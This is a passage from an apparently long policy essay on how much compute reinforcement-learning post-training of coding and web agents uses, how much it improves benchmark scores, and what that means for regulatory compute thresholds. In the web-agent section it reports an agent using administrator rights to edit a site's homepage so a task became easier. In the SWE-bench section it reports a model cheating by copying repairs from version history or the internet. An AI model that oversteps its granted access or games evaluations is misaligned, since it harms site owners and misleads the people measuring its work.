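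V4-Flash also illustrates how a given level of ability can fall below a fixed compute threshold as models need less compute to reach it. Its base model beats that of DeepSeek-V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. V3.2 is V3 with a further 0.94 trillion tokens of pretraining, according to *DeepSeek V4*, an online comparison of the company's models. That brings V3.2 to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so V4-Flash does better with nearly 30% less compute.

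### Counting the compute in reinforcement learning

For a model with $N$ active parameters, generating a token takes about $2N$ FLOP and training on it takes the usual $6N$. The $6N$ includes processing the token a second time, since the program that generated it did not keep the intermediate results. If the model generates $G$ tokens and trains on $T$ of them, the total is

$$C_{\text{RL}} \approx 2N\,G + 6N\,T.$$

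*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) uses the same accounting, with an optional extra $2N$ per token for a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model that some recipes use to keep the trained model from drifting too far. If the training software uses every generated token, reinforcement learning therefore takes $8N$ per token, or $10N$ with a reference model, compared with $6N$ for pretraining.

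In practice $G$ is larger than $T$, because developers throw many rollouts away. Let $r = G/T$ be the number of tokens generated for each one trained on. Generation then takes

$$\frac{2r}{2r+6} = \frac{r}{r+3}$$

of the total.

| Tokens generated per token trained on | FLOP per trained token | Share spent on generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8N | 25% |
| 2.5 | 11N | 45% |
| 4 | 14N | 57% |
| 10 | 26N | 77% |

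If a run generates four tokens for each one it trains on, generation takes 8 of every 14 FLOP, and the whole run uses 75% more compute than one that trains on every token it generates.

Such waste is common. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, measured several agentic coding runs for the research firm SemiAnalysis. In one, with a Qwen3 model that has 22 billion active parameters, the system started more rollouts than it needed and dropped the unfinished ones once it had a full batch. It discarded 60% of its rollouts this way. If the discarded rollouts were about as long as the others, $r$ was 2.5. In another run, with the model GLM-5, every attempt succeeded on an average of 55% of the problems, so the model learned nothing from those attempts. The average number of tool calls also rose from 20 to 51 during that run, so later rollouts took more compute.

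For agents, $G$ and $T$ in the formula have to include the sandbox's masked text, because the model still processes it both when acting and when training. Attention also matters more, because an agent's history can be very long. By the $2N$ rule, each token should take about a third more compute in V4-Pro than in V3.2, which has 37 billion active parameters. But DeepSeek calculates that with a million tokens of history, each token in V4-Pro takes only 27% as much compute as in V3.2, because V4 has a more efficient form of attention. Rewards can also use compute, since some developers have a second language model judge the attempts. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts reward evaluation as a third use of the compute budget, alongside rollouts and updates.

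Chip time is a poor guide to FLOP. In the run that discarded 60% of its rollouts, Chen and colleagues used 192 chips for generation and 64 for training. Generation therefore used three-quarters of the chips but, by the formula, less than half of the FLOP. A model writes one token at a time, and the chip spends much of that time fetching weights from memory instead of calculating. The training chips were idle 30% of the time because rollouts weren't ready, and they achieved 10.5% of their rated speed. A regulator who had only the rental bill and assumed the efficiency of a pretraining run would overestimate the FLOP considerably.

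### One run worked through

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes an unusually well-documented run. Together AI, a cloud company, and Agentica, a group that publishes open-source training software, trained Qwen3-32B to repair software using reinforcement learning alone. The run took six days on 64 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 is rated at about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in the number format most often used for training. At 30% of that speed, the run took

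64 × (6 × 86,400 s) × (9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × 0.30 ≈ 10^22 FLOP.

The compute for the later training run is 0.14% of the 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP estimated for the base model. The run used 9,216 chip-hours, which would cost about $23,000 at an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour.

The 30% is an assumption borrowed from pretraining, and the number of rollouts suggests that it is too generous. The team reports results after 200 updates, with 512 rollouts for each, or 102,400 rollouts in all. They tested the finished agent with a limit of 64,000 tokens. If every training rollout had been that long and the software had trained on all of it, the formula would give

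102,400 × 64,000 × 8 × (32.8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP,

or 0.024% of the base model's compute. Attention over such long histories might double that. The chips would then have averaged somewhere between 5% and 10% of their rated speed, which is in line with the measurements by Chen and colleagues. So 0.14% is better read as a ceiling than as a central estimate.

The Nebius team's run on Qwen2.5-72B seems to have used about as little compute. Assuming an average of 40,000 tokens per rollout, a hundred cycles of 3,000 rollouts come to 6.9 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 0.09% of that model's pretraining compute.

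Even at 10^22 FLOP per run, a developer would have to repeat the DeepSWE training about 290 times to bring Qwen3-32B's total up to the European threshold. By the simple estimate, V4-Pro is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP below the threshold, or 30 times the DeepSWE run. For almost any small team, then, the added training won't move a base model across the threshold unless the model was already very close to it.

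This figure leaves out two uses of compute. The first is the experiments that led to the successful run. The team also tried reinforcement learning on four versions of Qwen3-32B that had first been trained to imitate Anthropic's Claude models, and none improved after 100 updates. Training on two other sets of tasks gave only limited gains. Epoch AI finds that final training runs make up a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. If the final run here were also a small share, say a tenth, the total would still be only about 1.4% of the base model's pretraining compute.

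Alibaba also used compute for its own post-training of Qwen3-32B. The model can already "think", or write out its reasoning before it acts, and Together AI saw only limited improvement when it trained the model with that mode switched off. The team used its own compute for 200 updates, but those updates were effective partly because of what was already in the weights it downloaded.

### Runs that were not so small

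DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to the V3 base model, with no imitation phase beforehand. The model's score on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition mathematics problems, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 updates. R1-Zero answers questions and is not an agent, but the method for training agents is much the same.

Estimates of how much compute it used differ by a factor of five. Epoch AI puts it at one fifth of the pretraining compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 100,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or 3.75%. One fifth of V3's compute is 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. To do that in 100,000 chip-hours, each chip would have to average 1.8 × 10^15 operations per second. The H800 has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so this is nearly twice the rate used above for DeepSWE. The chips could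 reach it only by using a less precise number format and running at over 90% of their maximum speed in that format. If the chip-hours are right, one fifth is much too high. The share of FLOP may even be below 3.75%, because reinforcement learning tends to use chips inefficiently.

Still, 3.75% is about 27 times the share estimated for DeepSWE, and R1-Zero was an early model. Khatri and colleagues say reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. If the growth rates that Epoch AI reports for reasoning training and pretraining continued, a developer that started out using 1% as much compute for reasoning training as for pretraining would use equal amounts for both within about seven to fourteen months.

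At least one company, xAI, seems to have reached that point. When it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI and its risks, reproduces the chart in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* and judges that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind in November 2025. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the online comparison *DeepSeek V4* reports that post-training used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog and a weak source, reports that Cursor used more compute to post-train Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain its base model.

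Companies rarely disclose these figures, and those that do use different units. "Cost" may mean money, chip-hours or FLOP, and "post-training" may or may not include imitation and the training of reward models. V4 is even harder to assess because its developer trained many expert models, whose weights it did not release, to make the one it released. Nobody outside these companies can say with much confidence what share of a current leading model's FLOP went into reinforcement learning. But "little further compute" is out of date as a general claim about how developers make agents.

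### What more compute buys

Khatri and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on returns to compute. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. They compared design choices in runs of about 4,000 chip-hours, then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested removing each one in runs of 16,000 chip-hours. The study used more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s, including one run of 100,000.

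They found that the success rate $R$ on problems held back from training follows an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting success rate, $C$ is the compute used so far, and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of the long run and predicted the rest accurately.

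If $B$ is 1, the model has made 10% of its possible gain at one ninth of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 50% at $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 90% at nine times $C_{\text{mid}}$. Going from 50% to 90% takes nine times as much compute as going from 10% to 50%, and reaching 99% takes another 90 times $C_{\text{mid}}$. A developer that stops at 90% therefore uses one eleventh of the compute needed to reach 99%.

The performance ceiling depends on the training recipe. Using a more precise number format in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, while many popular refinements changed only how fast the model approached it. Some methods that looked better in short runs turned out worse in long ones. Extra compute therefore does not make up for a poor recipe. A small team that copies a good published recipe can get the same performance curve without repeating the 400,000 chip-hours someone else used to find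 it.

As with DeepSWE, the chip-hours make the long run look larger than it was in FLOP. The formula gives about 6 × 10^21 FLOP for its 7,400 updates, assuming the study's standard batch of 768 rollouts, each at the full length of 16,384 tokens. Even the slower H100 would execute 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP in 100,000 hours at 30% of its rated speed. A larger batch would account for only part of the difference. One of the longest reinforcement learning runs that anyone has described in detail might therefore be a smaller entry on a compute register than DeepSWE.

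Ord is more pessimistic about returns. In one of two charts that OpenAI published with o1, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score on AIME from about 33% to 66%. In the other, 100 times as much computation when answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. He concludes that a developer needs about 10,000 times as much training to match the improvement from 100 times as much computation when answering. A later OpenAI chart of o1 and o3 fits this pattern, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

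Ord explains the inefficiency in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, every token carries some information about what the model should have predicted, perhaps 3 bits by the later stages. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model may write 10,000 tokens, or a million on a long task, to learn at most one bit. On average, a result carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time, about half a bit at the Qwen chat model's 11.4% success rate, and 0.08 bits at 1%.

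By this measure, the 102,400 rollouts used to train DeepSWE provided at most 13 kilobytes of information about success, yet they nearly doubled the model's score on SWE-bench Verified. Ord accounts for this by noting that some bits are worth far more than others, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of the text on the internet is of little use. He suspects that the real weakness of reinforcement learning is its lack of breadth, because it makes a model much better at the tasks it practises but does little for others.

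Epoch AI's essay seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that reasoning training yields far more per FLOP than further pretraining. OpenAI's o1, in its most thorough mode, scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions where GPT-4o, its presumed base, scored 48%. Epoch AI thinks that the same compute spent on more pretraining would have changed almost nothing. (Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer.)

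The two claims are compatible because Epoch AI compares equal amounts of compute and Ord compares equal multiples. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in it raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining compute, or by 9%. When reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, which is 5.5 times as much. Each tenfold increase may improve the model by about the same amount.

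Ord's evidence comes mainly from one company's charts, which show mathematics scores and few absolute numbers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues in reply that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. This weakens Ord's forecast that such training will soon become too expensive to scale, but it does not affect the arithmetic about shares of compute, which holds for any method that starts from a small base.

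The size of the base model also affects what a given amount of training achieves. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They describe the error rate $L$ after $C$ FLOP of training by

$$\log L = -k\log C + E,$$

where $k$ measures how efficiently the model learns and $E$ depends on where it starts. If $k$ is 0.1, for example, ten times the compute cuts the error rate by about a fifth. Larger models had a higher $k$, but the advantage levelled off above 32 billion parameters, and on small budgets the 32-billion model did better than the 72-billion one because it could afford more updates. None of these runs went much beyond 10^20 FLOP, a hundredth of the DeepSWE estimate. Practising repeatedly on a small set of problems also worked nearly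 as well as using a larger set, which helps a team that cannot build many environments.

It is less clear how a developer with a very large budget should divide it between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits scaling laws to training runs, some on models with only 20 million parameters, and then searches about 400 combinations of model size and pretraining data for each budget. It finds that small budgets are best spent mostly on pretraining, and that reinforcement learning should get a growing share as the budget rises. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) works from equations for a much simpler network and finds that the best share for reinforcement learning rises at first and then falls. Neither is a reliable guide to what a company will do with 10^26 FLOP, but their disagreement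 is a reason not to assume that post-training will keep taking a larger share of the budget.

### Cheap first gains and costly competition

The second premise is therefore true of only some developers. A team that downloads Qwen3-32B can train it into a competent software agent with 10^22 FLOP or less. That is a thousandth of the European threshold and a ten-thousandth of the American one, and no plausible revision would lower either threshold that far. A threshold of 10^22 would cover many harmless projects, since pretraining a model with one billion parameters on two trillion tokens takes slightly more than that.

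For a company competing to build the best agent in the world, however, each further improvement takes several times the compute of the last one, and its rivals are spending heavily too. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, so that post-training alone drove 18 months of progress. If such a company trains a base model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and uses the same amount again for reinforcement learning, the total reaches 10^26 FLOP. A law with that threshold would cover the finished model if it counted both stages, but not if it counted only pretraining.

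The gains from a small amount of extra training also depend on what the original developer left undone. DeepSeek has already trained V4-Pro for agent work, so another 10^22 FLOP of general coding practice would probably add much less than it added to Qwen3-32B. If Ord is right that reinforcement learning mainly improves what the model practises, the best opportunities for a small team are in fields the original developer neglected. Making a specialist agent for one of those fields from a very capable base model could still take little compute, and its developer would have the least reason to appear on any register of large training runs.

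## How much better the trained agents perform

The third premise is that agentic post-training greatly improves a model's ability to act. Checking this requires the same model's scores from before and after the training, preferably in the same harness. Most teams that publish both scores use the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, as the Nebius team did for its Qwen agent.

### Scores before and after training

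Golubev and colleagues list their agent beside eight others, and three more papers extend the comparison. In *SWE-Dev*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba, to imitate DeepSeek-V3. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on demonstrations from newer teacher models and then with reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues used only reinforcement learning, on two newer and much smaller models.

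| Agent | Base model | Method | Stronger teacher | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius agent | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Imitation of its own successes, then reinforcement learning | No | 11.4% | 39.0% |
| DeepSWE | Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning | No | 23.0% | 42.2% |
| SkyRL-Agent-14B | Qwen3-14B | Reinforcement learning | No | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| Arctic-SWE-4B | Qwen3.5-4B | Reinforcement learning | No | 47.4% | 65.0% |
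| Arctic-SWE-9B | Qwen3.5-9B | Reinforcement learning | No | 56.2% | 65.7% |
| SWE-Gym-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Imitation | Yes | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| SWE-Dev-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Imitation | Yes | 6.6% | 36.6% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Imitation | Yes | 14.3% | 40.2% |
| SWE-Master-32B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Yes | 6.2% | 61.4% |

All nine agents improved, by 4 to 55 points. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B appears four times, with untrained scores between 6.2% and 14.3%, probably because the teams ran it in different harnesses. SWE-Master's untrained score of 6.2% comes from a harness called OpenHands, while its trained score of 61.4% comes from one called R2E-Gym. The change of harness can't explain much of the gain, since 61.4% is still 47 points above 14.3%, the highest of the four untrained scores.

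Some of the "after" scores also partly reflect help at test time. SWE-Dev-32B scored 34.0% under its usual limit of 30 turns and 36.6% when Wang and colleagues raised the limit to 75.

Base models have improved a great deal. Qwen3.5-4B solves 47.4% of the problems before any outside team trains it, more than the trained Nebius agent, which has 18 times as many parameters. (The harnesses differ, and Liu and colleagues leave out 17 of the 500 problems.) Alibaba had presumably already given the downloadable model much of the ability that outside teams were adding in 2025. Further training still raised its score by 17.6 percentage points.

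### What reinforcement learning itself adds

Song and colleagues, from Renmin University of China and the recruitment company BOSS Zhipin, published a score after each stage of training, which shows how much each stage contributed. They had two large open-weight models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, attempt tasks from public datasets three to twelve times each. They discarded the failed attempts and every task that the two models always or never solved. Training on about 60,000 of the resulting examples raised the score of the model they were training to 57.8%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 61.4%.

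Imitation accounted for 51.6 points of the 55.2-point improvement, and reinforcement learning for the other 3.6. Choosing the demonstrations by difficulty added as much as reinforcement learning did, since the imitation stage reached only 54.2% without that filter.

A difference of 3.6 points on 500 problems is not far beyond what chance could produce. At a true success rate of 60%, one pass through the benchmark has a standard error of

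$$\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 500} \approx 2.2 \text{ points},$$

and the difference between two independent passes has one of about 3.1. Testing both models on the same problems narrows this somewhat. A smaller SWE-Master, built on a model with 4 billion parameters, rose from 27.6% to 33.4% in the same stage, so the effect is probably real.

The model learned, among other things, how to use its turns. Early in reinforcement learning, about a fifth of rollouts ran out of time or turns while the model kept writing and revising its own tests. Nearly a quarter of these already contained a working repair that the model had not submitted. Song and colleagues began giving such repairs half the normal reward. The finished agent works longer than the imitation-trained one, often using 120 to 140 of its 150 turns, and runs more tests. When the team generated eight attempts per problem and had another model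 pick the best, the finished agent scored 70.8% and the imitation-trained one 70.2%, so most of the advantage disappeared.

Other teams have come close to SWE-Master's score without reinforcement learning. In Song and colleagues' comparison, daVinci-Dev scores 56.1% with 32 billion parameters and 58.5% with 72 billion. Its developers used mid-training, a round of training between pretraining and post-training, followed by imitation. Its harness differs from SWE-Master's, so the gap of three to five points is weak evidence about the methods.

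Reinforcement learning adds much more when the model has not already learned from a teacher. It nearly doubled the scores of both DeepSWE and the Nebius agent, which had previously imitated only its own successes. Liu and colleagues raised their agent's score from 47.4% to 62.0% using an existing set of tasks unchanged. But SkyRL-Agent-14B gained only 3.6 points. A model probably learns many of the same habits from a good teacher as from a good reward signal, so whichever comes second adds less.

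Training the model on new attempts of its own also seems to matter. Wang and colleagues tried two "offline" forms of reinforcement learning, which train on a stored collection of successful and failed attempts. The better-documented one reached 17.0% with 1,800 attempts, while plain imitation of 2,000 successful attempts reached 18.0%.

For the argument about registration, the choice of method hardly changes the compute. Song and colleagues went through their 60,000 examples five times, with at most 80,000 tokens in each. By the usual formula, the imitation stage took no more than

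60,000 × 80,000 × 5 × 6 × (32 × 10^9) ≈ 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP,

leaving aside attention and the teachers' attempts. That is less than half the upper estimate for DeepSWE. A rule that singled out reinforcement learning would miss an agent at 57.8% and cover it at 61.4%.

### Web agents at equal compute

Comparisons between teams mix the effects of method, data and budget. Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, avoided this by training one model in several ways and counting the FLOP for each. The model was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion was the teacher that produced demonstrations. Their count includes the FLOP used to generate those demonstrations, even the failed ones they discarded.

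They used two collections of browser tasks. MiniWoB++ has short exercises on a single page, such as picking a date. WorkArena has office tasks that run over several pages, such as ordering a laptop from a company catalogue. On tasks absent from training, the success rates were:

| Training | MiniWoB++ | WorkArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | Near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 43.5% | 0.0% |
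| Imitation only | 55.6% | 26.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 62.9% | 28.0% |
| The teacher, for comparison | 61.9% | 44.0% |

The WorkArena result for reinforcement learning alone would be expected from how group advantages are calculated, because the model almost never succeeded. After imitation, the model could learn from reinforcement learning, but it still could not do 14 of the 33 tasks, including some that the teacher also could not do.

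On MiniWoB++, agents trained only by imitation peaked after about 11 × 10^18 FLOP. Agents switched to reinforcement learning partway through reached the same level after about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, 45% less compute, and then improved further. Switching early, but not immediately, worked best. On WorkArena, reinforcement learning added 6.2 points on new versions of familiar tasks, but on entirely new tasks it added only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

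Six exaFLOP is less than a millionth of the European threshold. Finding the right settings took far more compute, because Vattikonda and colleagues tried 1,370 configurations. If each took 10^19 FLOP, the search used about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, slightly more than the upper estimate for DeepSWE. A team that copies the published settings can avoid nearly all of the search compute.

The scores include some successes that an employer would not want. On one hardware-ordering task, the agent used its administrator rights to edit its homepage, adding a direct link to the order form. The edit persisted, and later agents failed because the site had changed.

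### A small specialist against large generalists

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) asked whether a small model trained by reinforcement learning could beat much larger models without that training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 12 tasks from MLE-bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions in which the agent writes a program that trains a predictive model. The larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, ran in a harness that searched for better solutions for 24 or 100 hours.

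The small model got the best final score on 8 of the 12 tasks, and beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 22% on average. In a competition to identify plants from their leaves, its error score was 0.124 against Claude's 0.436. It did worse than Claude in a competition to match phrases from patents, scoring 0.527 against 0.805.

This improvement required two changes to the usual method. Programs take different lengths of time to run, so in a fixed period the training software receives ten results from a one-minute program for every result from a ten-minute one. This imbalance pushed the model towards crude programs that finished in under a second, so Yang and colleagues multiplied each update by the program's running time. They also gave partial credit for programs that loaded the data or trained a model before crashing, because most early attempts failed outright.

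The comparison favours the small model in several ways. The researchers picked tasks on which it could already produce at least one valid program in 128 tries, and they report the best of 128 attempts after training. The reward during training was the score on the competition's test data, which is also the final measure. Each of the 12 results comes from a separate model specialised for that task, so the results don't show that one small model could do all 12 tasks or handle a new one. The systems it was compared with also date from 2024.

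It is still good evidence for a narrow version of the third premise. Training took one to three days per task on eight A100 chips, which is at most 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP even if the chips ran at their full rated speed. An agent built for a single well-defined purpose, with a score that a program can compute, may not need a large base model or a large training run.

### What a SWE-bench score measures

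SWE-bench Verified has serious flaws. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or a sixth of the whole set) have tests that reject correct repairs. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and it no longer considers the benchmark a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI, whose page on SWE-bench Verified describes the audit, now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

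Tests that reject correct repairs lower a model's score both before and after training, so they are more likely to understate a gain than to create one. Problems that the model saw in pretraining are more worrying, because training might make it better at recalling their repairs. Golubev and colleagues checked for this with bug reports from May and June 2025, which are newer than their base model, and found a smaller but still large gain.

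| Stage of the Nebius agent | SWE-bench Verified | May 2025 tasks | June 2025 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.4% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After imitation | 20.5% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After the first stage of reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After the second stage | 39.0% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

Between 60% and 75% of the improvement carries over. The second stage added 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified but produced no measurable gain on the newer task sets, although these have only about 40 problems each.

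Liu and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced their original training tasks with a carefully checked selection. Arctic-SWE-4B's best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 62.0% to 65.0%. On two versions of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, its score stayed at 38.3% on one and fell from 60.5% to 59.7% on the other. They had used SWE-bench Verified to decide which version of the model to keep, which tends to inflate the score there. Training clearly improved the model overall, since the untrained model scored only 25.0% and 37.9% on the two versions of Pro. But a claimed three-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence of improvement.

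An agent can also find the answer in the project's version history or online instead of working it out. Liu and colleagues examined 60 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. When the model could access the history and the internet, it cheated in 19 of them and solved 65% of the problems. When it could access neither, they found no cheating, and it solved 50%. Song and colleagues block the commands that display the history but leave the network on so the agent can install software. A difference of a few points between these two teams' agents could come from such precautions alone.

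### Dependence on the harness

The largest doubts about the scores come from the harness. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (September 2026), Le, Cheng and colleagues published a controlled test of how much training matters compared with the harness. They trained Qwen3-8B by imitation, then by reinforcement learning on attempts collected in four harnesses: Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. One version of the reinforcement learning compared each attempt only with others in the same harness, and the other compared attempts at the same task across all four.

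Averaged over the four harnesses, reinforcement learning added 0.48 points in the first version and 0.77 in the second. Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The choice of harness mattered more, with average scores ranging from 2.14% in Aider to 9.27% in OpenHands, a difference of 7.13 points. In a fifth harness that the model had not trained in, the two versions changed the score by −0.03 and +0.13 points compared with imitation alone. The harness also had more effect than training on how often the model searched, edited or ran tests. By a standard measure of the distance between distributions, these frequencies changed at least 59 times as much between harnesses as they did with training.

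This is strong evidence about harnesses but weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because the model was small and solved fewer than one problem in ten. It also trained on a fixed set of 5,543 old attempts at 183 tasks, much like the offline methods that Wang and colleagues found disappointing. Le and colleagues collected fresh attempts once, halfway through another run, and saw no clear benefit. But the runs that produced large gains collected fresh attempts in every cycle.

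Stronger models' scores also depend on the harness. GLM-4.7 scores 73.8% in its developer's own harness and 66.2% when Song and colleagues run it in R2E-Gym. MiniMax-M2.1 falls from 74.0% to 68.4%. FrogNano, another agent built on Qwen3.5-4B, scores about 61% in its own harness and 56.4% in a plainer one. These differences of five to eight points are larger than the gain from reinforcement learning in SWE-Master, but much smaller than the total gains in most rows of the first table. The third premise therefore still holds, though some of the gain may be specific to one combination of model and harness.

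### The distance from closed agents

How far open-weight agents have trailed closed ones depends on who trained them. Wang and colleagues list the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as solving 53.0% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands, while their own agent solved 36.6% in 2025. SWE-Master passed Claude's score in 2026 with 32 billion parameters, and Arctic-SWE-4B has since passed it with 4 billion. Small teams therefore needed between one and two years to overtake a leading closed agent on this benchmark, using models that anyone can run on modest hardware.

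The large Chinese developers' models are closer to the frontier. Song and colleagues list three of these open-weight models at 73% to 74%, some 12 points above SWE-Master. When both run in the same harness, however, SWE-Master's 61.4% is only 4.8 points below GLM-4.7's score. DeepSeek reports that its V4-Pro is only slightly behind the best closed models, but developers choose which benchmarks to publish, so the real gap in 2026 is probably wider.

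The lag limits what a newcomer can do with downloaded weights, but the concern remains. If a closed agent is dangerous enough to need testing one year, someone may train an open-weight agent of similar ability within the next two years, possibly with a few days of rented computing.

### Expressing the gain as compute

Heim and Koessler's remark that post-training can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute goes back to Davidson, Denain and colleagues, who surveyed such improvements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They defined the compute-equivalent gain as the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the new technique. If $S(C)$ is the score of a model trained with compute $C$, and post-training raises its score to $S'$, the gain is the $k$ for which

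$$S(kC) = S'.$$

The idea suits a debate about compute thresholds, but it needs a steady relation between compute and score, which agent benchmarks often lack. In the harness of Golubev and colleagues, a March 2025 update of DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.6% with no added training, about the same as their finished Qwen2.5-72B agent. Yet DeepSeek-V3 took about 0.4 times as much compute to pretrain. Taken literally, this would make $k$ about 0.4, as if the Qwen agent's added training had done harm. The two models' developers had used different data and post-training, and those differences outweighed the effect of compute.

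Comparing two models of the same generation gives a more sensible estimate. Suppose Alibaba pretrained Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B on equal amounts of text, so the larger model took 2.25 times the compute. Before the training by Liu and colleagues, the larger model scored 8.8 points higher on SWE-bench Verified. The training added 17.6 points to the smaller model's score, twice that difference. If every further 2.25-fold increase in compute also added 8.8 points, the training was worth 2.25², or about 5, times the pretraining compute. The same calculation on the second version of SWE-bench Pro gives the same factor. For Qwen3.5-9B, the factor on SWE-bench Verified is only 2.4, so the benefit may shrink as the base model improves.

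Two points are too few to fit a reliable curve, so the resulting factor is too uncertain to write into law. The 2023 estimates are also out of date, because they mostly concern prompting, simple tools and short fine-tuning runs on older models. Before-and-after tests in a fixed harness have replaced them as evidence of what training adds, and fitted curves like those of Khatri and colleagues now relate performance directly to the compute spent on reinforcement learning. Still, the rough size of the factor matters for registration. If training a base model the size of DeepSeek-V3 improved it as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining compute, the resulting agent would match one pretrained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold, while its own recorded compute rose by less than 1%.

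## Whether the training adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Golubev and colleagues raised the Qwen chat model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 11.4% to 39.0%. The model may have become more reliable at repairs it could already make occasionally, which would be elicitation, or it may have gained the ability to make repairs it could not make before.

The difference matters to a regulator because it determines who could have discovered a dangerous ability, and when. If the base model already has the ability, its original developer could find it before releasing the weights, and a regulator could ask for the test results if that developer is registered. If the ability comes from later training, a regulator learns little about the agent from the base model's registration and has to rely on whoever did that training.

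A language model gives every possible sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability, so in principle any model can produce any text. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore ask what a model can produce within practical limits on attempts and search. They define training as eliciting an ability if it makes behaviour the model could already produce within those limits more likely, and as creating one if it lets the model produce behaviour that was previously outside them. So the same ability can count as latent if an evaluator is allowed a thousand attempts, but as new if the evaluator is allowed only ten.

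Some recipes penalize the model for drifting away from a frozen copy of the base model. The ideal result of such training is

$$q(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where $p_0(y)$ is the base model's probability of producing the attempt $y$, $q(y)$ is the trained model's, $R(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, training multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A success rate of 1% then rises to 99.6%, but a success rate of one in a million rises only to about 2%.

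If the developer made this trained model the new reference and repeated the process, the 2% would rise to 99.8%. Long training can therefore make a behaviour reliable even if tests of the original model would almost never have found it. In practice, the model would first have to succeed often enough during training to earn some rewards.

### Counting successes over many attempts

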